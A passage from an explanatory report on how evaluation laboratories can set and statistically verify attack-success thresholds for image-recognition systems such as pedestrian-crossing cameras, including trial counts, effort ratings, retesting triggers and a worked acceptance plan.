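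Under a proposed international project, the evaluation laboratory would choose the attacks instead of the provider. The proposal, on the website of BSI, the British standards body, would grade attacks on image recognition by the knowledge, computing time and number of queries they require, and by how noticeable they are. The laboratory would then choose attacks to match the risk. For a low-risk personal product, it would concentrate on black-box attacks by people with little expertise. The project seems to be ISO/IEC 25959, which DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* lists as a working draft begun in September 2025. The proposal's four levels resemble FIDO's levels for masks and photos, but would also cover optimised patterns.

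Standards bodies may also have conflicts of interest, because companies that will have to pass the tests can help write them. The Commission's request for AI standards called for measures to include small businesses and civil society as well as large companies, according to the JRC, the Commission's research centre. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, nevertheless questioned the transparency of the committee that writes the AI Act standards and the diversity of its experts. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the committee published its experts' employers and the reasons for its choices, outsiders could see who had argued for a weaker attack or a looser limit.

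## How to set and check a threshold for attack success

The AI Act makes the provider choose a threshold but gives no method for choosing it. A provider can start from the amount of harm it would tolerate, work out the attack success rate that would cause that much harm, and then run enough trials to show that the system's actual rate is lower. This usually takes many more trials than the physical tests described so far have used.

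### Four forms of threshold

| Form | Example | What it needs | How a supplier could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on success at fixed effort | After 20 days' work, no attack succeeds in more than 10% of trials | An agreed budget, a unit of counting and enough trials | Hire inexperienced attackers |
| Minimum effort before any attack succeeds | No attack works that takes an expert less than a month | A scale for effort and a definition of "works" | Overstate the time or skill an attack took |
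| Maximum drop from normal performance | Detection falls by at most 10 points under attack | Matched trials with and without the attack | Test where the system already performs badly |
| Maximum rate of harm | At most one injury in 100 years | Estimates of attack frequency and of what follows a success | Assume that attacks are rare |

A cap at fixed effort is the easiest to plan because the budget determines when the test ends. Conventional security testing already has a version of this approach. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes EN 17640, a European method with estimated work for each task, defined skill levels for evaluators, and acceptance criteria.

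A minimum-effort rule has to state how often an attack must work to count as a success, since one that works once in 50 tries could be counted either way. A limit on the performance drop also needs a minimum accuracy under attack, as the CIFAR-10 comparison showed.

Buyers care most about the rate of harm, but no affordable test can measure a rate as low as one injury in 100 years. The rate is more useful for deriving a limit on attack success that a laboratory can check.

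### From tolerable harm to a cap

The expected harm is

harm per year = attacks per year × encounters per attack × success rate × chance of harm given success

Suppose a city has cameras at 200 pedestrian crossings. Each camera keeps the traffic light red for cars while it detects someone on the road. An attacker puts up a printed poster that stops the camera from detecting people. All the numbers in this example are invented:

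- The city expects 5 attacks a year.
- Before someone removes the poster, 200 pedestrians are still on the road when the light would otherwise change.
- If the camera misses a pedestrian, the chance of an injury is 1 in 10,000, because most drivers see him and wait.
- The city tolerates 0.01 injuries a year from such attacks, or one in 100 years.

The highest tolerable success rate is then

0.01 / (5 × 200 × 0.0001) = 0.10

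or 10 per cent. The city can count pedestrians, and accident records help to estimate the chance of injury. It has hardly any evidence on the number of attacks, and the cap depends directly on that number. The last column shows how many independent trials without a single successful attack would support each cap with 95 per cent confidence.

| Assumed attacks per year | Highest tolerable success rate | Trials needed |
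|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | None |
| 5 | 10% | 29 |
| 50 | 1% | 299 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

A supplier who persuades the city to expect one attack every two years doesn't need to test at all. Attacks may also become more frequent as the success rate rises, because people are more likely to copy a poster that works.

The city can partly avoid the problem by calculating the harm per attack. At a success rate of 10 per cent, each attack causes an average of 200 × 0.10 × 0.0001 = 0.002 injuries, or one injury per 500 attacks. Officials can judge whether that is acceptable without guessing how often attacks happen. They can also cut the expected harm by three quarters with the same camera if street cleaners remove posters after 50 encounters instead of 200.

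Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, also define risk as likelihood times impact, but they note that a quantitative analysis is often impossible because meaningful measures and test data are lacking. A calculated cap is therefore only as reliable as the guess about attack frequency, and the provider should publish that guess with the cap.

### What attackers do in practice

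In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for evidence of adversarial attacks outside research. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. In their study of fraudulent web pages, mentioned earlier, the attackers used techniques that had been known for decades.

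Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as an example of what attackers face. Its first layers block attacks at scale, such as repeated queries, and an attacker has to get past every layer. They conclude that both attackers and defenders weigh costs, so a threat model should include those costs. They say only that they cannot prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

This evidence supports a low estimate of the rate of optimised attacks, but it is weak for signs and cameras. If a sticker made a car miss a stop sign, investigators might record it as an ordinary detector error. Spammers also need to reach many people to make money, whereas a vandal may be satisfied with disrupting one crossing. Even if optimised attacks are rare, attacks overall may not be, since some, like McAfee's strip of black tape, need no computation. An attack set should therefore include crude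 alterations such as tape, plain sheets and paint.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies shouldn't pay for a robust model, because attacks are unlikely and other safeguards are cheaper. They consider white-box attacks impractical in most businesses and cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for white-box attackers. They make an exception for products that an attacker can take home and reverse-engineer, which arguably includes a camera on a pole, since a thief could remove it.

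They also recommend random audits to estimate an upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacks. For rare physical attacks, an audit has to be very large. If each of the 200 crossings has 100 relevant pedestrians a day, the city's cameras handle 7.3 million a year. Five attacks with 200 encounters each affect 1,000 of them, or 0.014 per cent. The city would have to check about 22,000 randomly chosen recordings and find no attacks to show with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below that level. Looking for posters at the crossings would take much less work.

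Even a good estimate of attack frequency can become outdated. The 2020 paper *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* notes that once defences block the easier methods, attackers reconsider ones they had rejected.

### How many trials a cap needs

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

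upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An attack that fails in three trials may still work more than half the time. To check that the success rate is below a cap of 10 per cent, 29 trials are enough if none succeeds.

If the rule allows no successful attacks, good products will often fail. A product with a true attack success rate of 2 per cent, well below the cap, has a 44 per cent chance of at least one successful attack in 29 trials, and so of failing. A larger test can allow one success in 46 trials, two in 61 or three in 76 and still keep the upper limit below 10 per cent. With the 61-trial version, the same product fails only 12 per cent of the time. A supplier confident in its product should prefer the larger test.

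### Frames, approaches, prints and sites

These limits hold only if the trials are independent, and video frames aren't. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same sign in the same light from almost the same place. If the detector misses the sign in one, it will probably miss it in the next.

Suppose three vans make 30 approaches, the camera records 40 frames on each, and no attack succeeds in any frame. Treating the 1,200 frames as independent gives an upper limit of 0.25 per cent, while counting the 30 approaches gives 9.5 per cent. A common correction for grouped data estimates the number of independent observations as

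N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of frames, m is the number per approach, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same approach. With ρ = 0.8, the 1,200 frames are worth about 37 independent ones. If no attack succeeded at all, the recordings don't reveal ρ, so the cautious choice is ρ = 1, which means counting approaches.

The results of different approaches can also depend on each other. Suppose a tester makes ten approaches at each of six sites, again without a successful attack. If the sixty trials were independent, the upper limit would be 4.9 per cent. But if success depends almost entirely on the site, such as its background or camera height, the test effectively has only six observations and the limit is 39 per cent. A similar problem arises if every approach uses the same print, because a flaw in it, such as being slightly too dark, could affect every result.

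The right unit depends on what the tester wants to claim. Many approaches to one print at one site support a claim only about that print at that site. A claim about a whole city needs many sites, with a new print at each. If the budget allows only 60 approaches, one approach at each of 60 sites is much better evidence for the claim about the city than ten at each of six.

### Average, per-attack and worst-case limits

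Whether a result passes a threshold depends on how the tester groups the runs. In the test on four production cars, the overall attack success rate of 6.67 per cent would pass a cap of 10 per cent, but two of the altered stop signs fooled car C2 every time.

| Grouping | Highest success rate | Verdict at a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| All runs together | 6 of 90 (6.67%) | Pass |
| By car | 6 of 36 on C2 (17%) | C2 fails |
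| By attack and surrogate | 3 of 15 (20%) | Fail for two of the six |
| By attack, surrogate, car and sign | 3 of 3 (100%) | C2's stop-sign function fails |

More runs wouldn't correct the average. If Wang and colleagues had made 900 runs with the same pattern of results, 60 would have succeeded and the upper limit would have been about 8 per cent, which would still pass.

The cap on attack success should apply to each attack separately, because attackers repeat whatever works. An average is better suited to random hazards such as glare. A worst-case limit applies to every combination of attack, site and lighting. It gives the best protection, but each combination needs at least 29 trials of its own. A practical compromise is to set the cap per attack, test each attack across a mix of sites and lighting, and report the worst condition alongside the overall result.

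Small groups of runs can support a fail but not a pass. Three successes in three runs put the 95 per cent lower confidence limit at 37 per cent, far above the cap. Three failed attacks don't show that any of the other 28 combinations was safe.

### False alarms from many comparisons

Setting a separate limit for each attack also makes a good product more likely to fail by chance. Suppose a tester runs 20 attacks, each with 30 trials and a true success rate of 4 per cent. An attack exceeds the 10 per cent cap if it succeeds more than three times. The chance of that is 3 per cent for one attack but 46 per cent for at least one of the 20.

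The tester can repeat any attack with a suspicious result in new trials, under a rule fixed in advance. Dropping the attacks that exceeded their limits, or averaging them with others until the result looks acceptable, would defeat the purpose of separate limits.

Repeated testing can also let a bad product pass. A product with a true attack success rate of 10 per cent has a 4.7 per cent chance of getting through 29 trials without a successful attack. If the supplier submits it to ten laboratories, the chance of at least one pass is 38 per cent. The test report should therefore list every earlier test of the product.

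### Rating an attacker's effort

Security evaluators use points to rate how hard an attack is. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) gives example values for the time, expertise and equipment needed to attack cars. The knowledge and access ranges below come from the general scale that GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compares with the smartcard scale.

| Factor | Points |
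|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | From 0 if public to 11 if critical |
| Access | From 0 if unlimited to 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

On the automotive scale, a total of 13 points or fewer means that an attack is highly feasible. A total of 14 to 19 means medium feasibility, 20 to 24 means low, and 25 or more means very low.

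Suppose an expert spends five months designing a poster using public detectors and prints it on an ordinary printer. The attack gets 17 points for time and 6 for expertise, or 23 in all, so its feasibility is low. If the expert publishes the file, a layman can print it in an afternoon, and that attack gets 0 points. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* describes a similar drop in difficulty, where the first attacker may need months but a follower needs only the published procedure and the equipment. According to GlobalPlatform, smartcard evaluators rate finding an attack separately from carrying it out. Separate ratings would suit posters and stickers, which are much harder to design than to copy.

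However, a published attack isn't always easy to carry out. Hamon and Junklewitz judge feasibility partly by whether an analyst can reproduce an attack from its description or code, and they warn that research code often isn't ready for practical use. Wang's team had to rebuild all three attacks they tried on cars.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, uses such ratings to decide whether a product passes. Under its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluator searches research papers and other public sources for possible attacks, tests the relevant ones, and rates those that work. At one level of the scheme, a product fails if an attacker with less than "high" attack potential can exploit a weakness. Harder attacks don't cause a fail, but the evaluator reports them as residual vulnerabilities. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*,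 from the Swedish certification body, requires evaluators to report only residual vulnerabilities in the next category up, since evaluators would rarely notice much harder attacks.

The number of queries is a poor substitute for such a rating. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of the field, which a query count doesn't measure. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

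Ratings also make different attacks easier to compare. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 security papers and found that their assumptions about the attacker differed. It therefore classified the attacks using the risk method in ISO 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles.

### When to test again

A pass applies to the system and the attacks at the time of the test. The contract should list the events that require a new one:

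- Someone publishes a new attack within the threat model, or code for an old one. The effort rating may fall overnight.
- The supplier changes the software, including the tracker, the image compression or the detector's cut-off.
- The supplier changes the camera, the lens, the infrared filter or the glass in front of it.
- The operator moves the system to different surroundings, for example from lit streets to unlit ones.
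- An incident suggests that an attack has worked.

After a change to the model, the laboratory has to recompute its white-box attacks. The old patterns exploit the old weights, so a new model may resist them and still be just as vulnerable to new ones. Raff and colleagues suggest regular retraining because it shortens the useful life of an attack, but it also makes test results go out of date sooner. A supplier who retrains every quarter needs a test that the laboratory can repeat every quarter, perhaps using recorded scenes each time and new prints once a year.

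The ISO draft requires scheduled re-evaluations to repeat the original validation and document changes to the network and its area of use. If a network keeps learning in operation, the provider must test each update on old and new data. Otherwise, an update that improves results at new crossings could worsen them at old ones without anyone noticing.

### A worked acceptance plan

The following plan is for the city's crossing cameras. The numbers are invented, apart from the statistical limits.

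1. Threat model. The attacker wants the camera to miss pedestrians. He may put up one printed sheet of at most 60 by 80 centimetres. Most attackers have only public detectors, but one may steal a camera and extract its weights. The city deals with lamps, lasers and software break-ins separately.
2. Unit of counting. One trial is one person walking across once, on a closed road. The attack succeeds if the signal for cars turns green while the person is still on the crossing. If the recording fails, the laboratory repeats the trial.
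3. Thresholds. The cap for attacks prepared without the weights is 10 per cent, as calculated above. For attackers with a stolen camera, the city tolerates another 0.002 injuries a year and expects one attack every five years. The cap is 0.002 / (0.2 × 200 × 0.0001), or 50 per cent. Both caps apply to each design separately, with 95 per cent confidence.
4. Normal performance. The camera must detect every pedestrian in 299 ordinary crossings. It may hold the light red for an empty crossing in at most 3 of 153 cycles, which keeps the upper limit below 5 per cent. This second rule serves the same purpose as the false-reject limit in face recognition.
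5. White-box stage. The laboratory gets the weights and 20 working days to design adaptive attacks. It first checks that its attack always succeeds when it may change the whole image. It then prints its strongest design and tests it once at each of 30 sites. At most 10 of the 30 trials may succeed.
6. Black-box physical stage. A second team, without the weights, gets 20 days to prepare six designs on public detectors. They may practise on one camera for up to 200 walks, watching only the traffic light. They then visit 61 randomly chosen sites with new prints. At each site, one person crosses eight times, once for each design, once with a plain sheet and once with no sheet. Each design may succeed at most twice.
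7. Repeats. If a design succeeds three to five times, the team tests it once more at 61 new sites, with the same limit of two. Six or more successes in the first round are an immediate fail.

The repeat rule makes a good supplier much more likely to pass. If all six designs have a true success rate of 2 per cent, the camera has a 91 per cent chance of passing the black-box stage with repeats, but only 45 per cent without them. The rule weakens the city's protection only slightly. A design with a true success rate of exactly 10 per cent gets through 6.7 per cent of the time instead of 4.9 per cent, so the confidence is slightly below 95 per cent.

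The team visits 20 of the 61 sites in daylight, 20 at dusk and 21 at night, so the cap applies to this mix of conditions, not to each one separately. A design that succeeded in 20 per cent of night trials and never at other times would have about an 18 per cent chance of passing the first round. If most pedestrians cross in the dark, the city should require 61 sites at night.

These are the invented results:

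| Test | Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed in ordinary crossings | 0 of 299 | 0 | Pass |
| Unnecessary red lights | 2 of 153 | 3 | Pass |
| Strongest white-box design | 8 of 30 | 10 | Pass |
| Five black-box designs | 0 to 2 of 61 each, 3 in total | 2 each | Pass |
| Sixth black-box design, first round | 4 of 61 | 2 | Repeat |
| Sixth black-box design, second round | 5 of 61 | 2 | Fail |

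The camera fails because the trials of the sixth attack design are too few to show with 95 per cent confidence that its true success rate is below the 10 per cent cap. The design succeeded in 9 of 122 trials, or 7.4 per cent. The supplier may object that this is below the cap, but the plan put the burden of proof on the supplier before anyone saw the results. The camera fails even though only 7 of the 366 attack trials in the first black-box round succeeded, an average of 1.9 per cent.
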